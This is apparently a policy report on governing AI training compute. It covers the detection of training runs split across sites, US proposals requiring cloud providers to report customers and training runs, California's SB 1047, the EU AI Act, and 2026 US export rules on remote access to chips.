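Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. That is about right for an undivided run of 10^27 FLOP, but to detect a divided run, the regulator needs reports from every provider that could host part of it. A single large provider outside the scheme, perhaps in a country that hasn't joined, could host a part without reporting it. Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

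The plan also depends on spotting the link between sites. Seferis and Fist expect this to be easy, because the exchanges are large and regular and a normal training job has little need to send data outside. They are right if each exchange is 200 gigabytes, because a site exchanging every 1,000 seconds would send 17 terabytes a day. With Covenant's compression, the same site would send about 240 gigabytes a day, as many ordinary cloud customers do. Kryś and colleagues think providers might still recognise the pattern from the volume of data and the internet addresses at the other end, but only if they share information with each other, and a customer could probably mask the pattern. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the sites exchange almost no data. A developer might manage that by training separate parts of a model independently and joining them at the end, although nobody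 has shown this to work at the frontier.

A law could avoid much of this difficulty by reversing the burden of proof. All large jobs that one owner runs at the same time would count as one run unless the owner showed that they were separate. Developers keep logs of their runs, so an honest developer could usually show this. The burden would fall on companies that run many models at once, and they would have to let an inspector see those logs.

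A training run split across several sites would have fallen outside Executive Order 14110's single-data-centre definition, however large the run was in total. A November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips includes a clause on "linked data centers".

Enforcement also has to be coordinated across providers. In Google's decoupled system, when one site fails, the others keep training. If one of eleven providers cuts off a developer, the developer loses about a tenth of its chips and can keep training on the rest. The regulator would have to tell all the providers to suspend service at the same moment, before the developer could copy the model elsewhere.

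### Whether divided training defeats compute limits

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, makes the most detailed case that distributed training could undermine it. In Rahman's simulation, a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using clusters too small to fall under any proposed rule. The hardware would cost a few million dollars for the lowest threshold and several billion for 10^26 FLOP. The simulation extrapolates far from small experiments, and Rahman describes the figures above 10^26 as especially uncertain. Unlike in the scenario above, the developer buys the chips and never deals with a cloud company, so pooled reports from providers would not reveal the training.

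Some people who build these systems agree with this assessment and welcome it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralised training as a direct attack on the concentration of compute that governments rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an even more sceptical critic, Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing". On that view, a government could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic. The paper itself allows that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

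The usual reply, which Kryś and colleagues make, is that low-communication training changes how a developer can use compute but doesn't reduce how much it needs. The developer in fact needs more, to make up for the loss of quality. The chips remain expensive, and a few companies make nearly all of them. The largest developers can also adopt any improvement in the method, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. Each of Covenant's volunteer sites needed eight B200s, which are about as fast as 18 H100s. Every site would therefore have had to register under the draft treaty, which requires registration above the equivalent of 16 H100s.

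Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the cap. At 10^26 FLOP, a divided run still needs tens of thousands of H100s, and a government that tracks chips or collects reports from every sizeable provider has a good chance of noticing. At 10^24 FLOP, about 290 H100s could finish the run in 100 days, and half a dozen small rentals could supply them. With Covenant, a loose group of strangers has already trained a model using about half that much compute. Epoch AI similarly concludes that rules aimed at large data centres can't control models small enough to be trained over the internet. The maximum size of those models rises as the networks used to train them grow.

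Rahman's own remedies rely little on cloud companies. The most important is a register of chips that records who owns them and, eventually, where they are. Since divided training needs more hardware for the same result, a register makes it harder still. Rahman would also count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because chips with a lot of memory for their speed suit divided training. Rahman expects little from limits on bandwidth or from monitoring internet traffic, most of which is encrypted. (A cloud provider is better placed than an internet company here, since it at least knows which customer is using thousands of chips.)

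The other remedies predate AI. Investigators can follow the money spent on chips. Inspectors can visit suspect buildings at short notice, as American and Russian inspectors did at each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. A government can pay informants; US securities regulators, for example, give them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. An operation with hundreds of sites needs many people to install and repair its machines, and any of them could report it.

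## US attempts to make cloud providers report customers and training runs

A regulator can add up the parts of a divided training run only if somebody reports them. Between 2021 and 2023, two US presidents told the Commerce Department to write rules that would make cloud companies identify or report their foreign customers. The department published two detailed proposals in 2024, and California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered American customers too. None of these duties on cloud companies took effect. The federal measures called for providers to report on foreign customers and for American developers to report on themselves, but none would have required a provider to refuse an American customer for training too large a model.

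| Measure | Who reports or checks | About whom | Trigger | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | cloud providers | foreign customers | any account | none stated | never applied |
| Executive Order 14110, cloud duties (October 2023) | cloud providers | foreign customers | a run above 10^26 FLOP on a very fast cluster | left to later rules | revoked January 2025 |
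| Executive Order 14110, domestic duties | developers and cluster owners | themselves | a run above 10^26 FLOP, or a very fast cluster | under the Defense Production Act | one survey, then revoked |
| Cloud proposal (January 2024) | cloud providers | foreign customers | any account; extra reports on large models | up to twice the value of the deal; prison if wilful | not made final |
| Reporting proposal (September 2024) | developers and cluster owners | themselves | a run above 10^26 FLOP, or a very fast cluster | under the Defense Production Act | not made final |
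| California's SB 1047 (2024) | cluster operators | any customer | enough compute to train a very large model | $50,000 for a first violation, up to $10 million in total | vetoed |

### An order against foreign hackers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order was aimed at hacking and did not mention AI. According to the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), foreign hackers were renting American servers, then moving to new ones and destroying the evidence before investigators could get the records. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, O'Brien (2021) described the order as closing a longstanding security loophole.

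The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules under which US cloud providers would verify the identity of every foreign account holder. Providers would record the customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email address and telephone number. They would also log the internet address, date and time of each access. The rules would have no compute threshold and would cover even free trials, but they would not apply to American customers, however many chips they rented.

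The order also let the Commerce Secretary make providers close or restrict accounts, either for one foreign person with a pattern of malicious use or for customers in a country where such use was common. This was the closest these federal measures came to a duty to refuse service. But the power applied only to foreigners and hacking, and the Secretary could not use it until 180 days after the identity rules became final, which never happened.

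The Commerce Department asked for public comment in September 2021 and published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024, two and a half years after the deadline. By then President Biden had expanded the task to include AI training.

### Why foreigners and Americans got different rules

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 set separate reporting duties for domestic and foreign training. American developers were to report on their own large models, and anyone with a very large computing cluster was to report its location and total computing power. Cloud providers were to report training runs by foreign customers and to stop supplying any foreign reseller that did not report such runs.

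The split reflects the order's reliance on two different laws. The cloud duties relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency over a threat from abroad. In a message to Congress, the White House tied these duties to the existing emergency over cyberattacks and described them as rules about foreign persons. The domestic duties relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs.

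Neither law, as the order used it, gave the government a way to stop an American company from training a model. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to make providers refuse domestic customers whose training runs exceed a limit.

The reporting trigger was also stricter for Americans. If Calder, the hypothetical customer with 20,000 H100s, were American, it would have had to report its own training run above 10^26 FLOP. If it were foreign, its provider would have had nothing to report, because the interim definition for foreign customers also required a computing speed about five times what Calder's cluster could reach at 16-bit precision.

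When an American developer rented its chips, the cloud provider and the developer would have filed separate reports. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, Amazon would have reported a cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not that Anthropic was using it. Anthropic would have reported the training run. By comparing the reports, officials might have noticed a huge cluster with no declared training run, though the cluster could just as well have been running models for users.

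### The proposed rule for cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both orders in one draft rule. It would have required every US cloud provider, including American resellers, to have a written programme for identifying its customers.

Providers would have collected basic details from all customers, including Americans, but verified only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. BIS used the same definition of a beneficial owner as Egan and Heim, but its checks were looser than theirs. It dropped the national identification number as too burdensome and let each provider use any method that gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Under this standard, some providers might have traced a shell company to its real owner, while others accepted plausible documents.

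A second part of the proposal covered AI training. A provider would have had 15 days to report any deal with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included

- the customer's name, address, owners, payment details and internet addresses,
- the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates,
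- the model of AI chip used, and
- how the trained model would be protected from theft, with any relevant security breaches in the past four years.

A provider could work out the operations from its own billing records, but it would have to ask the customer about most of the last item.

BIS left the definition of a large model for later notices. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the wording could cover all sufficiently large models. The draft listed abilities such as finding software flaws and producing disinformation, which most large general-purpose models have to some degree. A plain compute threshold would have been easier for providers to apply, and it would have reduced the constitutional problem Lu identifies, since a provider would report a number instead of giving an opinion on what a model could do.

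Providers could not have avoided the reporting duty by deliberately staying ignorant. The draft defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable, and allowed officials to infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up partly by giving it cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the start-up will use them to train a large model. In another, a training job starts below the threshold and becomes reportable when it grows past it.

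The 15-day deadline would often have given the government notice before training started, because the 15 days could begin when the customer signed the contract. Reporting on sales through a foreign reseller would have been slower. The reseller would have had 15 days to tell the American provider, which would have had to file with the government within 30 days of the deal. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so it could have finished before the government learned of it.

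Providers would not have had to cut off the foreign customers they reported. But after inspecting a provider's compliance, Commerce could have recommended measures to address the risk of a foreign-owned company training a large model on the provider's machines. It could also have reviewed the deal under its separate powers over foreign technology transactions, which allow it to prohibit some of them. The draft therefore gave officials a possible way to stop a foreign customer's training run, but did not specify how large a run had to be before they were required to stop it.

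The maximum civil fine was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP at April 2026 rental prices, the maximum would be roughly $230 million to $960 million. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity rules but not from the training reports. A larger gap was that the rule did not treat foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as US providers. Unless such a subsidiary counted as a reseller, it could have rented out chips abroad without these duties. If one company trained a model for a foreign client in a building owned by another, the company doing the training would have had to report it, rather than the building's owner.

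### Costs and objections

BIS put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be very useful. The low figure assumes that 25 companies are affected, that 20 of them need to set up a programme, and that each of those 20 opens 100 relevant accounts a year. The resulting total of 2,000 accounts for the whole industry is surely too low, since BIS itself says that four large providers dominate the market. The high figure adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which BIS thought would not be affected, and assumes 1,000 new accounts per company.

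Even the high figure comes to only about $93,000 per company. But BIS counted only the working hours of managers and lawyers, not new software or lost sales. It allowed 20 minutes for each report on a training run, which is hard to believe for a form that covers four years of security breaches.

Handling reports on large training runs and reports from foreign resellers accounts for about 9% of the estimated cost, at both the low and high ends of the range. Most of the rest comes from setting up and running identity checks on ordinary foreign customers. A rule that applied only to customers with enough chips to approach a training limit would avoid most of that work.

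BIS also summarised 21 comments it had received after its 2021 notice. These came before AI training was part of the plan, so they concern identity checks aimed at hackers. Many commenters supported keeping records on a wide range of cloud services, and some wanted the data to help the police. Most said the rules would be a burden. The industry had no standard set of customer data, although providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

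Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get past them. Others expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. Both objections are stronger for hacking than for frontier training. A hacker needs only a few cheap servers, which thousands of companies can supply, while perhaps six to nine companies outside China could supply a training run of 10^27 FLOP. A customer planning such a run could still hide its owners behind a front company.

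Many commenters wanted BIS to publish good security practices and exempt companies that followed them, while others thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the rules. BIS mostly sided with the first group. Some commenters also asked BIS to respect European and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that those laws either didn't protect the information it wanted or had exceptions that covered it.

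### Quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners

BIS had already begun to carry out the domestic half of Order 14110, though the duties on cloud companies were never used. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning very large models.

In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reports quarterly. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), American companies and individuals would have had to email the agency if they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to anyone acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the model and the results of safety tests, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting, a company with nothing new to declare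 would have had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

This schedule works for monitoring an industry, but it is too slow to enforce a cap. Suppose a developer files its report on 15 April, decides a few days later to train a new model, and starts on 1 May with 100,000 H100s. It can pass 10^26 FLOP around 30 May, more than six weeks before its next report is due on 15 July.

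BIS, which was not planning a cap, justified the proposal by citing the military's need for reliable AI. It wanted to know whether the government should act to "stimulate development" of such models.

The draft also changed the definition of a large cluster. Order 14110 had counted only machines in a single data centre with links of more than 100 gigabits a second. BIS dropped the single-site condition but raised the required link speed to 300 gigabits a second. Sites linked for low-communication training would still not have counted as one cluster, since Google's test of the method used links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. But the separate threshold for training runs applied regardless of location, so an honest developer would have had to report a run split across sites anyway.

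The rule covered anyone "coming into possession" of a cluster, but BIS did not define possession, so a developer that rented an entire data centre might have had to report the cluster as well as its training run. BIS could also ask about topics not on its list, so it might have asked cluster owners to name their tenants.

The agency expected between zero and 15 companies to be above the thresholds, and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is trivial for a frontier developer. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully withheld information would have faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The prison term might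 deter an executive, but the fine is too small to deter a company that spends $100 million on a single training run.

### California's bill covered American customers

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to what a training limit requires. It aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from powerful models, whoever trained them, and its duties on cluster operators applied regardless of a customer's nationality.

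The duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". At first this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or a costly further-trained version of one. The operator had to

- establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the compute for,
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model,
- repeat these checks each time the customer used that much compute again,
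- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request, and
- be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the customer's training or finished models.

The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down, but it did not say when they should do so, and it set no maximum size for a training run. Operators also did not have to send the state regular reports. An operator that checked a customer and concluded it was about to train a covered model could still lawfully rent it the chips. The customer, as the developer, then had duties under other parts of the bill, including having a safety plan.

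These provisions would have added a check on domestic customers and a duty to be able to cut them off, both of which are missing from the federal rules. They would not have covered Meta when it trained on its own chips, because the duties applied only where there was a customer. The cost condition would also have excluded some runs as compute became cheaper. At the lowest April 2026 rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $115 million, so a further 13% drop in price would take it below $100 million.

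Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to regulating models by their size and cost, arguing that this could create a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection was to the bill's thresholds in general, not to customer checks in particular. Senate Bill 53, which California passed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold for developers but left out the duties on cluster operators.

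### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instructions to report foreign training runs and to have American developers report on themselves. Neither of the 2024 proposals had become final.

The revocation left in place Order 13984, which Trump had signed himself. The White House's 2025 message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, lists it among the orders amending the cyber emergency first declared in 2015. Commerce could therefore still write rules for identifying foreign cloud customers. These rules could probably cover some customers of resellers, because the order mentions people who sublet computing. Commerce would have a much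 weaker basis for requiring reports on AI training, which the order does not mention.

The power to send surveys also survived, because it comes from the Defense Production Act and an older executive order. Without a new law, the government could use it to ask American developers, and presumably their cloud suppliers, about large training runs. Because the US has no cap on training runs, the government could not use the answers to enforce one.

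Neither proposal shows signs of revival. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* listed the September proposal as unfinished in November 2024, and its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the cloud proposal as not enacted in March 2025. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS was relatively inactive on export controls for most of the following year and a half and retreated from some other proposed restrictions, but has signalled more activity. BIS's later rules on remote use of chips are export controls.

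Trump's own order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, calls for a classified process with which companies may test their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The results would identify which models count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service describes this oversight as voluntary and notes that it stops short of licensing. Because the tests measure what a model can do, they do not give cloud companies a figure to compare with the amount of computing power a customer books.

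### Europe's "providers" are developers

The European Union's AI Act places many duties on "providers", and Article 3 defines a provider as someone who "develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", or has one developed, and puts it on the market. A cloud company is therefore not the provider of a model just because a customer trains it on the company's chips. When Anthropic trains a model on Google's chips, Anthropic is the provider, and Google is a provider only of its own models, such as Gemini.

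Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the EU when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, and must keep a record of the compute it used and how long training took. According to the Act's introduction, developers reserve compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. The cloud company that took the reservation has the same information, but these rules do not require it to tell anyone.

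Article 25 is the closest the Act comes to imposing a duty on suppliers. Companies that supply tools or services for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, must agree in writing to give the system's developer the information and technical access needed to comply with the law. This could conceivably apply to a cloud company, but it would give the information to its customer, not to a regulator.

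## US attempts to control remote access to chips abroad

For years, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced American AI chip could rent the same chip in another country. US export controls covered the sale and shipment of chips, and BIS, the agency that enforces them, did not count renting as either. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. It requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese customers more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The rule and the measures that led up to it target foreign rivals and do not limit what American developers may train.

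| Date | Measure | Effect on renting |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | BIS opinion on cloud computing | no licence needed |
| November 2023 | licence for chips sold to Chinese-owned companies anywhere | none |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | never enforced |
| January 2026 | conditions on sales of H200-class chips to China | buyers must screen and list remote users |
| January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act passes the House | would let BIS control renting directly |
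| May 2026 | BIS guidance | none; confirms the 2023 licence duty |
| November 2026 | remote access rule | licence for supplying data centres that rent large amounts to Chinese companies |

### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS advised that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The regulations BIS enforces apply to items, meaning hardware, software and technical information. A cloud customer sends a job and gets back the results, while the hardware stays where it is. BIS also did not consider a program exported if a foreign customer used it on an American server but could not download it and received no code or licence key.

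This made more sense before AI training became a large business. A company that rents a server to run its payroll gets only payroll figures, but one that rents 10,000 chips to train a model gets the model. The government restricts the chips largely to keep rivals from training such models.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, cites reports that China could rent 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise its access to advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026. The percentage is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all the rented chips worked on one training run at 40% of peak speed, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks, though they are presumably spread over many sites and customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control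 Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

### A licence that follows the customer's headquarters

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could therefore avoid them by having a subsidiary in another country place the order. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dealt with this from 17 November 2023. A seller now needed a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. (Companies that meet this test are called *restricted companies* below.)

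The 2023 rule covered only chip buyers. A restricted company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer order 5,000 H100s without a licence, but a Singaporean data-centre company could buy the same chips and rent them all to that subsidiary.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group. It also added controls on some advanced models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

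In guidance issued with that announcement, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence to sell chips to a foreign infrastructure-as-a-service provider if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train AI models for a restricted company and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This gave chip suppliers a reason to ask about a data centre's customers. But a supplier rarely knows what a model is for, and the guidance did not cover ordinary commercial training.

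Abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule also unintentionally cast doubt on the 2023 headquarters test. For the most powerful chips, the rule had moved that test into a different part of the regulations, as part of the new worldwide licence. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence, exporters asked whether the test had lapsed too. BIS took a year to settle this in writing. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the test still applied everywhere outside the United States. BIS said that, "until further notice", it would not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. The guidance did not cover renting, so the Singaporean company could carry on as before.

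### Customer checks as a condition of sales to China

The January 2026 change in policy on chip sales to China has received attention mostly for allowing exports of Nvidia's H200. It also made the buyer's treatment of its own cloud customers a condition of the sale. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter has to supply, among other things,

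- a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for keeping military, intelligence and weapons users from using the chips remotely,
- a list of intended cloud customers in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or with a parent company there, and
- confirmation that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence application does not name, unless BIS agrees.

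Nvidia would therefore have to vouch for the cloud company's customers. The list covers intended users at the time of the application, but a cloud company's customers change every week. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a Chinese developer that rented these chips from releasing its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. The cloud company would have to prevent such a release without being able to read its customer's files.

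BIS says it will routinely check the exporters' statements. This is much harder for data centres in China, where American officials depend on the Chinese government for access. The agency expected about 100 more licence applications a year, with 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is hardly enough time to find out who a Chinese data centre's customers are.

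For each type of chip, the same rule caps the total computing power sold to China at half the amount sold for use in the United States. This restricts China's total supply but does not limit the size of a single training run.

Oddly, the rule also left Chinese companies facing a stricter review for H200s in Malaysia than in Shanghai. BIS reviews applications for Shanghai case by case, but presumes it will refuse those for Malaysia.

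### The Remote Access Security Act

Many in Congress thought BIS needed a new law before it could control chip rentals at all. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate's version, S. 3519, was still in committee when IAPS analysed it later that year.

The Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's powers, so that BIS could write rules on remote use as it already does on shipments. It would not by itself require anyone to refuse a customer. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an expansion of the agency's authority but refers to a "perceived" gap, and lawyers disagree about how much BIS could already do. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects cloud companies to need better customer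 checks and records of individual transactions.

The two versions differ in scope. As IAPS describes it, the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service. A customer could avoid it by using a managed service, where the customer uploads its data, chooses some settings and lets the cloud company's software do the training on the same chips. IAPS recommends adding such services, which the industry calls *platform as a service*. This seems clearly right for a law that caps training, since the size of a run does not depend on whose software starts it.

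The House text is broad enough to cover finished software used over the internet, which would include AI models. IAPS gives an example of existing confusion about remote use. The Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. The letter defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the country "in any manner", which may or may not include letting a foreigner type questions into it. Anthropic shut off access, so it apparently read the letter as covering remote use.

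*AI Export Controls*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, acknowledges that the Act would probably hold back foreign adversaries but argues that it would also limit AI development in the United States. Lost sales could plausibly have this effect, because foreign customers help pay for American data centres. The effect on frontier training is probably small while chips are scarce and American developers are signing contracts for every large cluster they can find.

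### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS acted before the Senate did. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves the 2009 opinion in place, so renting access to chips is still not an export. Instead, anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

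Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the clearest account of the rule's details. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

Suppose a Japanese company orders 4,000 H100s for a new data centre and plans to rent 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

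1. **The order.** The seller asks who will use the chips. The subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, so it is a restricted company. Its 500 chips have a combined TPP of 7.9 million, which is below the threshold, and the seller can ship without a licence under this provision.
2. **Growth.** Six months later, the subsidiary wants 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP. The Japanese company now needs a licence of its own before it provides them. This would be true even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.
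3. **A second site.** The Japanese company offers the extra 400 chips at another of its data centres. If the two sites are *linked*, their totals count together. Linked data centres are facilities connected so that they share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data as a single whole.
4. **A second provider.** The subsidiary instead rents the extra 400 chips from an unrelated company. Each provider is now below the threshold, and the rule has no obvious way to add the two together.

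The seller's duty depends on what it knows, but deliberate ignorance is no defence, as in the 2024 cloud proposal. BIS also expects sellers and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who indirectly owns them. A data centre that rents to a reseller is also responsible for indirect access, so it has to ask who the reseller's customers are.

A headquarters test is simpler to apply than the beneficial-owner checks that Egan and Heim proposed, but it catches less. Chinese investors who held 40% of a Singaporean start-up would count as beneficial owners under the usual 25% test, but the start-up would probably not be a restricted company, because its ultimate parent would not be in China.

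Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to restricted companies when the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

The only type of work the rule exempts from licensing is "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees. BIS regards these as less dangerous. To apply the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is running, which the rest of the rule mostly doesn't require. Companies train recommender systems and chatbots on the same chips, so a large Chinese social network could truthfully declare that it was renting chips for recommendations and later use some of them to train a language model. Experiments on workload classification have tested whether a job is training,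 which doesn't show what the resulting model is for. The provider could ask for evidence, but it would usually have to rely on the customer's word.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed, which must be done monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian or European competitor could not. The exemption covers only this licence, so Microsoft would still need the other licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to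 a restricted company.

The rule also tightens checks on factories that make chips for foreign designers, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How much training the threshold allows

Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, such as about 340 of Nvidia's B200s. Renting 760 H100s at April 2026 prices costs between $11 million and $46 million a year.

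At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 760 H100s deliver about 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second, or about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year. A restricted company can do that much training at one data centre every year without anybody needing a licence. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the company could do a training run of that size in under four months.

The table compares the threshold with proposed caps and existing reporting levels.

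| Size of run | Time needed on 760 H100s | Chips needed for a 100-day run, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 38 days | 0.4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about a year | 4 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.5 years | 38 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 105 years | 380 |

This threshold is sensible for keeping Chinese developers from training frontier models on rented chips. Training a 10^26 FLOP model in a reasonable time at one data centre requires renting dozens of times more computing power than the threshold, so differences in efficiency or the use of 8-bit numbers are unlikely to change whether a developer exceeds it. The threshold is about 130 times lower than the speed threshold in Executive Order 14110.

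The chip threshold would be too high to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a customer could complete such a run in 100 days with fewer than half that many chips. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it would work well as a first filter, and the provider would then examine the few customers above it.

The threshold depends on the chips' combined speed, not on how long the customer uses them. This makes the rule easy to apply, because a provider can tell from the order whether a job crosses the threshold, without tracking use over time. But a provider appears to need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a restricted company for one day, and not to rent it 700 for three years. A training cap limits total operations, so it would have to count time as well.

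It is also unclear how the threshold applies to several customers. BIS's summary refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s at one site. Together they have about 15.8 million TPP, but none is close to the threshold alone. Morrison Foerster lists how to add up computing power as one of the main issues companies should comment on.

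The clause on linked data centres stops a provider from splitting one customer's chips between two of its own connected buildings and treating each building as small. It is less likely to catch a customer who splits a training run among separate providers. Sites using DiLoCo arguably work "as a unified whole", but each provider might see only some encrypted traffic to an unfamiliar address and would not know how many chips were at the other end.

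If dividing a training run reduces quality as much as estimated earlier, a restricted company would need about 18 data centres, each just below the threshold, to train the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP model in a year. This would take a lot of work, but a company with a few hundred million dollars could do it. The rule doesn't require providers to report customers below the threshold, so officials wouldn't receive the information they need to detect it.

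### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not seem to cover renting out chips in the United States, although its text refers at one point to data centres "wherever located". A company needs a licence only when it exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. If Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, it does none of these things, even if the data centre then rents every chip to a company in Beijing. BIS's summary also refers to "overseas data centers", and its announcement to data centres "in third countries".

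*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions that depend on where the customer has its headquarters, so they can apply even if the data centre is outside an embargoed country. Chips going to China itself already required a licence.

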